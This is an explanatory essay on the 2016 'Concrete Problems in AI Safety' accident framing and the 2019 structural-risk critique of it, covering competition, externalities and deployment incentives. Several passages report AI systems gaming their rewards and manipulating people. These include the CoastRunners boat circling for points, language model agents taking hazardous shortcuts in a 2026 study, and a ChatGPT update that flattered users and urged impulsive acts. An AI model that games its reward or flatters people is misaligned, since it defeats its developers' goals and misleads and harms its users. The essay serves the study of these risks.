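# The accident framing of the 2016 machine learning safety problems and the structural-risk critique

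## The two texts and the ideas needed to follow the dispute

AI safety is the study of how to keep artificial intelligence systems from doing harm. People in the field disagree about what causes that harm. Some look mainly at the system and the mistakes its designers made in building it. Others think the designers' situation deserves at least as much attention, including how close their rivals are, what their employers pay them to achieve, and who suffers the consequences when something breaks.

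*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) is about accidents, roughly meaning the unintended harm that results when people design or train a machine learning system badly. The accident framing is the view that AI safety means preventing such accidents through technical work on the system. In *Thinking About Risks From AI*, Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) objected that the habit of sorting AI risks into accidents and misuse hides the incentives and competition behind many of them.

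### The authors and their readers

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* appeared in June 2016. Three of its six authors, Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Dan Mané, worked at Google Brain, then Google's deep learning research group. Jacob Steinhardt was at Stanford, Paul Christiano at the University of California, Berkeley, and John Schulman at OpenAI, a research laboratory less than a year old. They wrote for other machine learning researchers. Public worry about AI went well beyond what researchers could test, and in Google's announcement of the paper, *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion*, Olah (2016) called most earlier discussion "very hypothetical and speculative". The paper set out five research problems, with experiments to try. OpenAI's announcement, *Concrete AI safety problems* (2016), described the aim of preventing accidents more plainly, as "ensuring that AI systems do what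 people actually want them to do".

The 2019 text is an essay by Remco Zwetsloot and Allan Dafoe, published on 11 February on Lawfare, a website about law and national security. Zwetsloot was a doctoral student in political science at Yale and a research fellow at Georgetown. Dafoe, also a political scientist, was an associate professor at Oxford, where he directed the Center for the Governance of AI. Governments had adopted nearly 20 national AI plans over the previous year, and the two wanted the people behind such plans to consider more than faulty systems and bad actors. They argued their case with examples, reported no new data, and offered their view as a complement to existing work on accidents and misuse.

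The dispute was not between two hostile camps. Zwetsloot and Dafoe thanked OpenAI for institutional support and colleagues including Amanda Askell and Miles Brundage for ideas. By July of that year, Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), all writing from OpenAI, had used both texts together in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*.

### Training a system to raise a score

A programmer who writes ordinary software spells out the steps the computer is to follow. In machine learning, developers write a formula that scores behaviour, the objective function, and a training procedure then adjusts the system so that its scores go up. In today's neural networks the adjustable parts are weights. These, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) explains, are the strengths of the connections between simple processing units. The system produces an output, the formula scores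 it, the procedure shifts the weights slightly in a direction that should raise the score, and the cycle repeats an enormous number of times. (Often the formula measures error and training pushes it down, which comes to the same thing.)

In reinforcement learning, the kind of training that matters most here, developers let the system act, reward good results and penalise bad ones, and adjust the weights so that well-rewarded actions become more likely. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company does this with the models behind ChatGPT. The model writes responses to a prompt, and the company scores them using several reward signals, such as whether they are correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like them. It then updates the model to make the higher-rated responses more likely. No signal directly measures whether an answer benefited the user,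 so the developers choose measures that usually correlate with that benefit.

Training raises the score, which is only a stand-in for what the developers want. Jack Clark and Dario Amodei reported an early example in OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), after training a system to play the boat-racing video game CoastRunners. The game awards points for hitting targets along the course, but none directly for finishing it. The trained boat circled in a lagoon, hitting the same three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way along the track, yet on average it scored about 20 percent higher than human players. The training procedure had raised the score, as it was built to do. The mistake was to assume that a high score meant finishing the race.

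Amodei and colleagues give a more everyday example. An office-cleaning robot that uses more bleach has usually done more cleaning. But if the robot is rewarded for using bleach, it may pour the bleach down the drain. Economists call this pattern Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target.

In April 2025 the same thing happened to a widely used product. OpenAI had changed how it trained one of ChatGPT's models, partly by adding a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked good by itself, but together they produced a model that flattered people, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive acts. The company's tests had come out well, and the small group of users who tried the update early seemed to like it. OpenAI released it even though some expert testers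 said the model felt slightly off, and started withdrawing it four days after the rollout began. The company said early on that users' ratings sometimes favour agreeable answers, and that this had probably made the shift worse.

The problem persists in more capable models. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) tested four language models on small grid puzzles that researchers had designed in 2017. Some of the puzzles have two scores, a reward *R* that the system receives and a hidden score *R\** that measures what the designers intended. In one such puzzle, the short route to the goal runs through a hazard. All four models took that route, whether or not a supervisor was present. GPT-5-mini averaged 28.09 on *R* and 13.39 on *R\**, while a perfect player would score about 40 on both.

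A fair objection to this test is that a poor hidden score might reflect a misunderstood task, since the prompts did not state the goal. Stating the goal in a boat-race puzzle did raise one model's hidden score from −9.06 to 21.96, still well below the maximum of about 45. But when Çağatan and Zhao trained smaller models on the visible reward, the gap between the visible and hidden scores grew.

### A brake, a ramming and a delivery bonus

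Road traffic offers a familiar case of each kind of harm in the dispute. Start with a faulty brake. In 2018 Volkswagen recalled more than 8,000 vehicles over a brake part that could lengthen stopping distances or cause a loss of control. A crash that followed from such a fault would be an accident. Nobody wanted it, and the cure is a better brake. (The 2016 paper is about machine learning systems only, so the brake is a likeness rather than an instance.)

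If a driver maliciously steers a car with no defects into a crowd, the harm comes from misuse, meaning that a person used the car unethically. The obvious responses are to stop the driver or deny them access to the car.

Suppose a delivery company pays its riders a bonus for every meal that arrives within twenty minutes. The riders speed, and sooner or later one of them hits a pedestrian. The brakes worked, and the rider meant no harm. A court might still blame the rider for speeding, but if that rider quits, the next one will have the same deadline and bonus.

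Real deliveries are similar. *Occupational injuries and health risks among food delivery riders in China*, a 2026 review, reports that riders with strict deadlines may speed, cut across traffic or ride against the flow when they meet congestion. *Online on-demand delivery services of food and alcohol*, a 2023 review, cites research on 18 Chinese cities, where the arrival of food delivery services was associated with an average of 611 more road incidents and 51 more deaths per city per year. Those figures cover all the effects of the services, including having more riders on the road, so they don't show how much of the harm comes from deadlines or bonuses. It is just as hard in the case of AI to separate the effects of an incentive from those of the changes that accompany it.

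Social scientists describe the contrast between the ramming and the bonus as one between agency and structure. Agency is a person's capacity to choose and act independently, and structure is the incentives, competition and institutions within which people choose. The two mix in practice. Someone at the delivery company chose the bonus, perhaps because a rival was promising faster meals.

The company can make this choice partly because it does not pay for all the consequences. A cost that falls on people other than those who decide is an externality. *What Are Externalities?* (Helbling, 2010) gives the traditional case of a polluter who counts the direct costs of production but not the harm to the neighbours, and so produces more than would be best for everyone. Suppose the delivery company's bonus brings in 100 a day in extra profit and causes crashes that cost 150, of which the company pays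 20. The company gains 80, while society as a whole loses 50. The economist Arthur Pigou suggested in 1920 that governments tax polluters by the amount of the harm to others. A tax of 130 would turn the delivery company's gain of 80 into a loss of 50, so the company would drop the bonus.

Askell and colleagues expect the same gap in AI, since a serious failure could hurt many people who neither built nor bought the system. They therefore expect companies to spend too little on preventing such failures, even without competition from rivals.

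In a race to the bottom, each competitor lowers its safety standards to keep up with the others, and all of them end up less safe than they would prefer. No competitor can easily stop the race alone, because one that keeps a higher standard risks falling behind.

Askell and colleagues describe how competition between AI companies can make their systems less safe. Several companies are building similar systems, and coming first brings larger rewards than coming second. Careful testing takes time and money. If one company cuts back on testing to move faster, it improves its expected place in the race and worsens everyone else's, which gives the others a reason to cut back too. Once they have all done so, their order is much the same as before, but every system is riskier.

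This argument depends on conditions that may not hold, and Askell and colleagues say they are analysing the more pessimistic scenarios. It requires an advantage to being first, which doesn't always exist, because a latecomer can build on the leader's research and knows more about the market. It also depends on who bears the consequences of failure. Drug companies also gain from reaching the market early, and Askell and colleagues think the most plausible reason these companies do not race to the bottom is that regulators, courts and customers make an unsafe drug expensive for the company that sells it. Competition is also not harmful in itself. In a price war, all the firms earn less, but shoppers mostly benefit.

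### Two questions to keep apart

The dispute contains two factual questions that are easy to confuse. The first is whether competition and deployment incentives make AI systems fail. (A deployment incentive is a commercial, career or strategic reward for releasing a system sooner or with fewer safeguards.) The second is whether the accident framing led researchers to overlook those pressures.

Answering yes to one of these questions does not settle the other. Competition may cause many failures, but safety researchers may have known this and left the subject to economists. Or the framing may have narrowed what researchers looked at, but what they missed may matter little.

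To show that an incentive caused a failure, someone has to show that the failure would have been less likely without it. OpenAI's flattering model illustrates how hard that is. The company's account covers the reward signals, the lack of a test for sycophancy before launch, and the decision to launch despite some testers' unease. It gives users' favourable reactions as the reason for launching and does not mention rivals. Commercial pressure could have played a part, since users' approval is worth money, but the account does not establish that it did, and a company explaining its own mistake has little reason to volunteer this. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, to which more than 100 experts contributed, is more direct about the general tendency, stating that the pace of development can create pressure to put speed before risk management. That statement does not specify how large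 the effect is or which failures it explains.

Answering the question about neglect requires a record of what researchers studied and an estimate of what they would have studied if nobody had framed the field around accidents. The narrow scope of the 2016 paper proves little, because its authors wrote that they strongly supported work on economics and policy. The paper's reception is more suggestive. Karnofsky (2016), writing for the funder Open Philanthropy in a post also titled *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, recommended the paper as a guide to the research in this area that the organisation would be most excited to fund. He mentioned that four of the paper's authors were friends and technical advisers of Open Philanthropy. Funding for a particular framing can steer a young field, but it is much harder to know whether the same money would otherwise have paid for the study of competition.

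## What Concrete Problems in AI Safety counted as an accident and what it left out

The accident framing started from a definition that *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* words in three slightly different ways, probably unintentionally. The differences lead to opposite answers about whether a common kind of harm, one that a developer foresees and tolerates, counts as an accident.

### Three wordings of one definition

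In the abstract, and almost word for word in the conclusion, Amodei and colleagues define accidents as "unintended and harmful behavior" that can result from the "poor design" of AI systems in real use. In the introduction, they write that this behaviour emerges when developers specify the wrong objective function, are careless about the learning process, or "commit other machine learning-related implementation errors". At the start of Section 2, they define an accident "very broadly" as a case where a designer had some objective or task in mind, but the system "designed and deployed for that task produced harmful and unexpected results".

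The definitions of an accident in "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" differ on what causes the harm. "Poor design" could include a badly placed off switch, while the list in the introduction covers only machine learning mistakes. The definition in section 2 doesn't require a mistake, so it would also cover harm that even a careful designer could not have prevented.

The other change is from "unintended" to "unexpected". A person can expect a result without intending it, as when a dentist expects to hurt some patients. A harm that a developer foresees and tolerates is therefore an accident according to the abstract but not according to section 2.

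### The robot with a known fault

The paper's running example is a fictional robot that cleans offices. In one case, it has to move a box across a room with a vase of water in its path. If the designers reward the robot only for moving the box, it will probably knock the vase over, since going around takes longer and its objective function does not penalize breakage.

This story includes designers but no company. Suppose a company is building the robot, and its engineers notice during testing that it breaks a vase about once a month. Fixing this would take three more months of work, but a rival's robot goes on sale in six weeks. The managers therefore ship theirs as it is, and it begins breaking vases in customers' offices.

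Under the abstract's definition, the broken vases are accidents, because nobody at the company wanted them and an objective function that ignores vases is poor design. They also count under the introduction's definition, but less clearly, because the objective function was wrong but the company had decided to leave it wrong by the time the robot went on sale. Under section 2, the breakages are harmful but hardly unexpected, at least to the company. One could reply that the engineers did not expect them when they wrote the objective function, or that the customers never expected them. The answer then depends on whose expectations count, and when, which the paper does not specify.

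The most sensible reading takes the abstract's wording as the definition and section 2 as a loose paraphrase. Later writers have mostly read it this way. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) quotes the abstract and credits the 2016 paper with setting AI safety's early technical agenda. On this reading, the broken vases are accidents only because of the objective function. The managers' decision to ship doesn't affect the classification, even though no customer would have lost a vase without it.

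One can reasonably defend leaving the managers out. If researchers found a general way to make robots careful about their surroundings, the repair might take a day instead of three months, and the managers would have little reason to skip it.

Safety engineers had considered long before whether an expected event can be an accident. In an article on the field's standard definitions, Peter Ladkin quotes the engineer Nancy Leveson's 1995 definition of an accident as an "undesired and unplanned (but not necessarily unexpected)" event that causes some specified level of loss. By that definition, the robot's breakages are accidents even if the managers expected them. In a later set of slides, *A Systems Approach to Safety and Cybersecurity*, Leveson also includes intentional losses. That usage makes sense for an engineer who wants to prevent losses whatever their cause, but it removes the distinction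 between accidents and misuse.

More recent definitions of "accident" in AI differ. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) reserves the word for failures that occur even though the developers had good intentions and followed "reasonable safety practices". This presumably excludes the robot, since shipping a known fault is not reasonable. Yet it also describes AI developers as often following the "move fast and break things" habits of consumer software, which conflict with the testing that prevents accidents. The resulting failures seem not to meet its own definition. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), which cites the 2016 problems, "accidental" harm is just unintended harm, which a system can cause while doing its assigned task well.

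Using the word "accident" loosely can distort a count of AI failures. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (Williams and Yampolskiy, 2021) describes a scheme that classifies the agency behind a failure as accidental, negligent, innocuous or malicious. The robot's managers would count as negligent. But when Williams and Yampolskiy reviewed the 92 incidents then in a public database of AI failures, they reported only on malice. They found some degree of it in 8 incidents and concluded that, if the database was representative, most AI incidents happen by accident. Any number of the other 84 could have involved a system that someone chose to release despite knowing about a fault.

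The same two authors draw on an older tradition that traces accidents to organisational causes. In 1984 the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that accidents are inevitable in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled, meaning that trouble in one part spreads quickly to others. Later theorists added that organisations drift towards danger over time, as a good safety record makes people complacent and staff and managers depart from written procedures to work more efficiently. The study of accidents can therefore include the pressures on an organisation, but Amodei and colleagues narrowed the term by tying it to the design of the AI system.

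### Five problems, sorted by stage of design

Amodei and colleagues sort safety problems by "where in the process things went wrong". The designers may have written the wrong objective function, which leads to negative side effects or reward hacking. They may know the right objective but find it impractical to evaluate often (scalable oversight). Or the objective may be right, but the system may still do harm while learning (safe exploration) or in conditions unlike those it was trained in (robustness to distributional shift).

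Amodei explained the scheme to Seth Baum, who ran the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, in an August 2016 conversation that Conn (2016) published as *Transcript*. Amodei called it a natural way for a researcher to break the subject down. The scheme follows an engineer's work and has no stage for the decision to release the system. Several of the problems also start from a commercial choice already made.

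The vase is an example of a negative side effect. Designers could penalise the robot for breaking vases, but it might then short out a socket or damage the walls, and nobody can list every mishap in advance. Amodei and colleagues therefore look for a general penalty on changing the environment. The simplest would measure the distance *d*(*sᵢ*, *s₀*) between the present state of the room, *sᵢ*, and its state at the start, *s₀*. But a robot with this penalty would resist all change, including changes that people make. A better version compares the room with how it would be if the robot had done nothing. However, doing nothing can also cause harm, for instance when the robot is holding a heavy box.

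Any penalty of this kind needs a weight, so somebody has to decide how many seconds of delay a vase is worth. The paper suggests giving the robot a limited "budget" of impact but doesn't discuss who would set the budget or what would influence them. A company whose customers pay for their own broken vases has reason to allow more breakage than one that must replace the vases itself.

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" comes closest to addressing structural risk in a short passage that treats avoiding side effects as a stand-in for the real goal, "avoiding negative externalities". Amodei and colleagues note that a side effect everybody likes is not a problem, and they suggest building a robot that understands the interests of the people around it and takes care not to harm them. Economists would ask who makes the decision without bearing all its costs. Here the decision-maker is the robot, so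 the remedy is to make it more considerate. If the decision-maker had been the company, the remedy might have been a tax or a liability law.

Researchers mostly followed the passage in the direction of the robot. *Be Considerate* (2021) quotes it and reports on agents that take account of how their actions affect others' future welfare and ability to act. A setting makes the agents anything from self-centred to selfless, and someone still has to choose the setting. Most research on side effects did not go even that far. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (2020) found that existing work had studied only what a single agent does to its environment. (Raji and Dobbe later tried the 2016 problems on real cases, in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024).)

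Askell and colleagues applied the idea to companies. Their examples include a biased tool for assessing defendants before trial, which harms the defendants more than the courts that buy it, and a faulty reward function in a critical system. Harm from such a reward function would be both an accident in the 2016 sense and an externality for the company.

The racing boat that circled in the lagoon was an example of reward hacking, in which a system scores well in a way that defeats the purpose of the score. If the designers reward the cleaning robot for not seeing any mess, it can disable its vision. If they reward it for cleaning up messes, it can make new ones. Amodei and colleagues reject the view that such failures merely reflect the incompetence of individual designers. They think it more fruitful to look for general causes that make a good objective hard to write, such as a robot having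 only imperfect sensors to check the state of an office. This reasoning resembles the point that replacing one delivery rider with another changes little, although all the general causes they list are technical.

One of these causes is a feedback loop. If a system shows popular advertisements in larger type, they attract more clicks and seem more popular still, so a brief burst of interest can become permanent dominance. Amodei and colleagues are not very worried about this case, because a company can catch an obviously broken loop in testing or replace the system when results are bad, at the cost of "a temporary loss of revenue". But a company has much less reason to look for a fault that makes money, and the paper does not discuss such faults.

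Scalable oversight is the problem that most openly involves money. The cleaning robot should throw away sweet wrappers and keep stray phones. It could get every case right by asking everyone in the office about every object, but as Amodei told Baum, "no one would sell any robots to do that". Ideally, the designers would score the robot by how happy a user would be after inspecting the office for a few hours. That is too expensive to do for every training example, so they rely on cheaper signals, such as whether any dirt is visible. The technical task is to make better use of a few expensive evaluations. One proposed experiment would give a system its reward on only a random 10 percent of training episodes and test whether it learns nearly as well as it would if rewarded on all of them.

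Whether human checks are "too expensive" depends on the company's budget. Suppose a robot earns its maker 20 a day and comes across 100 objects that might belong to someone. Each check by a human costs 1, so the company can pay for ten checks and keep a profit of 10. If a rival then cuts its prices and the robot's earnings fall to 12, the company can afford only two checks at the same profit. The robot will throw away more phones, even though nothing about the robot has changed. Better methods would help at either budget, since the robot would learn more from each check. But the size of the budget depends on competition and on what a lost phone costs the company, and Amodei and colleagues take that budget as given.

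A system that learns by trial and error has to try actions whose results it cannot predict, and safe exploration means doing so without disaster. The robot should experiment with ways of mopping, but it should not put a wet mop in an electrical socket. In simple cases, engineers can write a rule by hand, such as one that makes a robot helicopter climb if it gets too close to the ground. For complicated cases, Amodei and colleagues suggest learning from human demonstrations, practising in simulation, or exploring only where the worst outcome is tolerable. They think some exploration in the real world will probably always be necessary, but they do not consider where it would take place or who would bear the risk. A company may find it cheaper to let its robots learn in customers' offices than to build a good simulator.

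Distributional shift means that a system is used in conditions that differ from those it was trained in. A cleaning robot trained on factory floors might use chemicals that are too harsh for an office, or meet an office pet for the first time and try to wash it with soap. Amodei and colleagues want a system that often performs well in the new conditions and can tell when it is performing badly. They assume that developers will have little or no labelled data from those conditions. Sometimes nobody can get such data, but the robot's maker could pay for a month of office trials before selling it to offices. Whether the company does so depends partly on how soon it wants the sales.

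### The topics left to others

Amodei and colleagues describe accidents as one of AI's potential impacts on society, and they say they strongly support work on privacy, security, fairness, economics and policy. Section 8 lists six related topics: privacy, fairness, security, abuse, transparency and policy. "Abuse" means the use of machine learning systems to attack or harm people, which is close to what others call misuse. They write that research on all six has "both urgency and great promise" and that many of the topics overlap with accidents.

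The categories overlap in places. Amodei told Baum about a Google photo app that had labelled people of colour as gorillas, and he partly attributed the error to the small number of non-white faces in the training data. The error is therefore a case of distributional shift, one of the five problems, but it is equally a case of unfairness, which is on the list of topics for others.

More importantly, the list omits the social causes of accidents, such as a rival's launch date. The paper covers the technical causes of accidents, and under "Policy" Amodei and colleagues put the question of how to predict and respond to the economic and social consequences of machine learning. But no heading, including those for problems the paper leaves to other people, covers why a company ships a robot with a known fault.

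*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* could have included competition as a cause of accidents. A month earlier, in May 2016, Karnofsky's *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* had sorted the dangers into misuse, accidents and "other risks", which were the effects of widespread use, such as lost jobs. He put competition under accidents, warning that if institutions ended up "racing" to deploy powerful systems, they might not take enough precautions.

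The reasons Amodei and colleagues gave for their narrow scope concern a related topic, superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Much public discussion of AI in 2016 was about it. They thought such extreme scenarios led to imprecise speculation, and they wanted problems "ready for experimentation today". They expected work on these problems to be useful against both near and distant risks. Olah likewise described the five problems as minor at present but important for future systems. Amodei emphasised to Baum how much science gains from testing an idea, seeing which part holds up, and trying again.

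These are good reasons for setting aside superintelligence but weaker ones for setting aside commercial pressure, which existed in 2016 and which economists could study with data. Division of labour better explains that omission. Amodei said in the same conversation that he and some of his colleagues were interested in fairness and the economic impact of machine learning, but that "not everyone can work on everything". He didn't mind if a large fraction of the field left social questions to others, as long as enough people took them up, though he thought too few had been doing so a year earlier.

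Baum was less confident that this would happen. When he was an engineer, he recalled, his colleagues would listen politely to his concerns about social effects and then tell him to get back to work. Amodei hoped that researchers would move towards neglected topics as the popular ones filled up. Baum's experience was that they do not always go where the need is greatest. Neither of them had figures to offer. The disagreement matters because the narrow scope of the paper does little harm if Amodei was right about how researchers choose their subjects, and could do a good deal if Baum was. (Some of the paper's authors later wrote about competition themselves.)

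### The proposal to make "AI accidents" the standard term

Lee Sharkey proposed in an online forum that people working on AI safety should talk less about "AI risk" and more about "AI accidents". His own page for the article, *An intervention to shape policy dialogue, communication, and AI research norms for AI safety*, gives its date as 1 October 2017, fifteen months after the 2016 paper and sixteen months before Zwetsloot and Dafoe's essay.

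Sharkey took his definition from the abstract of the 2016 paper, but traced the idea to a 1984 afterword in which the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky warned that the more freedom we give our servants in how they carry out our wishes, the more we expose ourselves to accidents. Sharkey argued that "accident" was the more persuasive term. He said "AI risk" made newcomers think of science fiction and made sceptics and worriers seem further apart than they were. "Accident", in his view, implies that nobody meant any harm. It also puts small and large failures on one scale, so that people who disagree about catastrophe can still agree on preventing crashes. He noted that engineers talk about preventing car accidents, not about reducing "car risk".

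His examples stretched the definition. They included a self-driving car crash, a household robot that cooks the cat, and racist algorithms in the justice system, a subject Amodei and colleagues had listed separately under fairness. He also included the flash crash of 2010, when American share prices plunged and recovered within minutes as automated trading systems reacted to the market and to one another. That crash is difficult to attribute to the poor design of any single system.

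Sharkey acknowledged that some catastrophic risks from AI are not accidents, and he made an exception for people who were also working on those risks. He still wanted the public conversation to centre on accidents.

In the comments, some readers thought the word was too small for a global catastrophe. Others found it too vague, because it would make people think of robots bumping into things. One of them feared that university departments would relabel ordinary robotics as accident prevention to attract funding, as chemists had once relabelled their work as nanotechnology. Another warned that AI researchers might endorse "preventing accidents" while thinking only of self-driving cars, and suggested testing the phrase in a survey. Sharkey thought such confusion was unlikely. Nobody in the exchange had evidence about how people understood the term.

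The most substantial objection was that "accident" suggests a one-off departure from normal behaviour, which better programming could fix. The commenter worried about systems that would do harm by working exactly as their developers had specified. Sharkey answered that poor design covers more than bugs, which is true of the 2016 definition. The commenter replied that the complaint was about the impression the word gives, whatever the definition. The robot with the known fault partly supports this complaint. A manager who calls the broken vases accidents is using the word correctly, but most listeners will assume that the company had not expected the breakages.

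The term "accident" also appeared in policy writing, including the title of a later brief, *AI Accidents: An Emerging Threat*, from Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group that advises policymakers. The brief divides AI failures into three basic types: robustness, specification and assurance. All three are problems with the system or with people's ability to check it, although the brief also covers conditions that make such failures more likely.

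## The 2019 argument that accidents and misuse leave out structure

In 2019, Zwetsloot and Dafoe criticised the habit of dividing AI risks into accidents and misuse in discussions of AI policy. They called this "a prevailing approach in the field", common in introductions to the subject and in comments by scholars and journalists. They did not name *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. They defined accident risks as harms from AI systems "behaving in unintended ways", which is close to the wording of the 2016 abstract, but their typical example was a self-driving car that crashes because it misunderstands its surroundings. They thought analysts had used the two categories well, but that the categories missed a great deal.

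### Where the idea came from

Some of the people who used the two categories knew that they left something out. In *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2018) considered only cases in which somebody uses AI, or breaks into an AI system, to undermine someone else's security. The 26 authors included Dafoe himself, as well as Amodei and Steinhardt, who co-wrote the 2016 paper. They left unintended harm to the AI safety literature, citing the 2016 paper among other works. They also excluded dangers that arise between parties who mean no harm, such as a "race to the bottom" on AI safety, or a conflict that gets out of control because autonomous weapons act so fast. They called these dangers "real, important, and urgent". This is the only mention of the race to the bottom in either text, and neither analyses it.

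Six months later, Dafoe (2018) named the missing subject "AI systemic risks" in *AI Governance*, a research agenda for the new field. He contrasted these "relatively neglected" risks, which arise among many agents who compete and cooperate, with "AI accident risks", which arise from a particular system that somebody designed. His example was nuclear war. AI might change the military balance faster than governments could develop the understandings and institutions to cope, which would make an unwanted war more likely even if no system failed and nobody misused one. Dafoe thanked Amodei, Olah and Zwetsloot, among others. The 2019 essay replaced "systemic" with "structural" and built an argument on the contrast.

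In the agenda, Dafoe also defined AI safety as the technical field, concerned with how people build AI, and AI governance as the field concerned with the institutions and incentives around the builders. He treated the two fields together as covering all the necessary work. So when he complained that a way of sorting risks hid competition, he was not saying that safety engineers should have studied competition themselves.

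In 2020 he applied the idea to the combustion engine, which contributed to urban sprawl, blitzkrieg warfare, strategic bombing and climate change. It is hard to blame any one person or group for these results, or to find one whose better behaviour would have prevented them.

### The argument in four steps

Zwetsloot and Dafoe's case for the structural perspective runs roughly as follows.

1. People who analyse accidents or misuse tend to look only at the last step before the harm, meaning the system that misbehaved or the person who misused it.
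2. This draws policy towards the last step too, and so towards making an engineer more careful or stopping a wrongdoer.
3. In many situations, the risk would stay about the same if any one agent behaved differently.
4. Analysts therefore also need to study incentives, both how AI changes them and how they affect decisions about AI.

Zwetsloot and Dafoe argue that the accident and misuse perspectives tend to consider only the last step before a harm. That charge is too strong for some of the work it covers. Amodei and colleagues traced accidents to the designers' choice of objective function, which comes well before anything goes wrong. People worried about misuse had begun to discuss reviewing AI research before publication, as Zwetsloot and Dafoe mention, and such a review would take place long before any wrongdoer acted. But both groups had mostly not looked at the pressure on the people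 taking these earlier steps.

Treating the two kinds of risk in isolation may also have led researchers to overlook a conflict between them. An AI system that reliably does what its users want is less likely to turn against people, but it is also more useful to a user who wants to hurt someone. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025), which cites the 2019 essay, calls the lack of attention to this problem nearly universal. It suggests that this is plausibly because researchers have analysed both risks without their social context.

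Zwetsloot and Dafoe's claim about policy also has a weakness. They wrote that someone who thinks about misuse will try to change a malicious person's motives or access to the technology, and that someone who thinks about accidents will try to improve "the patience, competence or caution of an engineer". That describes the 2016 paper poorly, because Amodei and colleagues were looking for general methods, and a good general method changes what every engineer can do. The essay also gives punishing the guilty to deter future misuse as an example of policy aimed at the last step before harm, but deterrence works by changing other people's incentives, so a structural analyst might well recommend it.

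### The avalanche and the one-agent test

The third step is the most important to the argument. It tests whether a risk would stay much the same if a single person, company or system behaved differently. Zwetsloot and Dafoe compared situations where it would to an avalanche, and wrote that it may be more useful to ask what made the slope so steep than what set the snow off. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, a later post written with the AI policy researcher Jess Whittlestone, explains that this is because many people could start the avalanche, and preventing it would mean stopping all of them.

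The avalanche image fits a danger that many people could each set off, such as the release of a harmful program that anyone can write. It fits less well when only three or four companies can build the system in question. Suppose 100 skiers cross a slope and each has a 1 percent chance of starting an avalanche. The chance that at least one of them starts one is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63.4 percent, and if one skier stays at home, it falls only to 63.0 percent. With just two skiers, keeping one at home lowers the chance from a little under 2 percent to 1 percent.

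Competition can also make a single agent unimportant, even when there are few agents, because someone else may step in when one holds back. When a delivery rider quits over an unsafe deadline, the company hires a replacement. Similarly, if a careful AI company takes longer to release its product, a less careful rival may win its customers, and the public ends up using the less careful product. The avalanche image leaves out this kind of replacement, since a skier who stays at home gives nobody else a reason to ski.

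Zwetsloot and Dafoe wrote that the structural perspective "starts from the assumption" that there are many situations of this kind. They did not try to prove this or estimate how many there are, so their case for it depends on their examples.

### How AI could change incentives

The essay's oldest example is the First World War. On one prominent interpretation, Europe's railways helped cause and widen the war. Armies planned to move troops by train on interlocking schedules, so a government had to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all. In a crisis, that left leaders little time to find out what their neighbours intended and little chance to make a limited move, even if they only wanted to defend themselves. On this account, the railways made war more likely even though they worked as intended.

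Zwetsloot and Dafoe added that historians and political scientists still debate how much the railways mattered. The example therefore shows how a technology could cause harm without an accident or misuse, but it is weak evidence that one did. It also involves more human choice than the avalanche image suggests, since army planners drew up the schedules and might have made them more flexible.

Their main example involving AI concerns nuclear deterrence. A nuclear state deters attack by being able to retaliate after an enemy strikes first. This ability, called a secure second-strike capability, depends on the enemy being unable to find and destroy most of the state's weapons.

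Suppose that state B has 100 nuclear missiles, some of them on submarines, and believes it needs 20 to survive an attack in order to deter state A. At first A can locate 30 of them, so 70 would survive, and B can wait during a crisis without losing its deterrent. Then A uses AI to collect and process data from satellites and other sensors, and can now locate 90. Only 10 would survive. In the next crisis, B has a reason to escalate before A can disarm it, even though B has no wish to conquer anyone. A can work this out too, so it has a reason to move first.

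The war that follows might be fought entirely with weapons that contain no AI. Zwetsloot and Dafoe pointed out that AI would still have raised the risk of it. They also said that it "remains to be seen how plausible this scenario really is". A would have to find nearly all of B's weapons at about the same time, and B could respond by building more or hiding them better.

This example passes the one-agent test less easily than one might expect, because if only A has the tracking system, A could lower the risk by giving it up. Perhaps the best answer is that B would have trouble confirming that A had done so. B's fear is enough to create the danger, whether or not the system exists or works.

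Zwetsloot and Dafoe mentioned four other possible effects more briefly. Many analysts worry that AI will help attackers in cyberspace more than defenders, which would give states more reason to break into one another's networks before a crisis and to escalate quickly during one. AI may favour large companies and so lead to monopoly. Dafoe's agenda describes how better AI attracts customers, whose data then improve the AI. AI may also make replacing workers with machines more attractive, and it may erode privacy by making personal data easier to collect and sell.

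These economic examples are less clear-cut than the nuclear one. A company that sells personal data may be using AI unethically, which fits the essay's definition of misuse. Zwetsloot and Dafoe conceded that privacy erosion could involve malice and claimed only that it doesn't have to.

### How incentives change decisions about AI

Existing incentives can also make AI more dangerous, including in cases that first look like ordinary accidents. The essay's domestic example is the fatal 2018 crash of an Uber self-driving car, after engineers under pressure to impress had turned off its emergency braking. Its international example is autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without a person's approval.

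The NZ Herald reported that Robert Work, the Pentagon's second most senior official under Presidents Obama and Trump, said while in office, "We will not delegate lethal authority to a machine to make a decision". He made an exception for events too fast for people to react to. Zwetsloot and Dafoe quoted his view that the United States would take up autonomous weapons only if its adversaries did so and it found itself "at an operational disadvantage because they're operating at machine speed". In an interview published by the Center for Public Integrity, he asked at what point in a war at that speed the human becomes "an impediment".

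If one side's weapon waits ten seconds for a person's approval and the other side's fires after one second, the cautious side may lose the fight. Careful testing can have a similar drawback. Breaking Defense (2017) asked whether a military AI system that is predictable to its own side in testing would also be predictable to the enemy in battle. In both cases, a general who fully understands the risk of an accident may still accept it.

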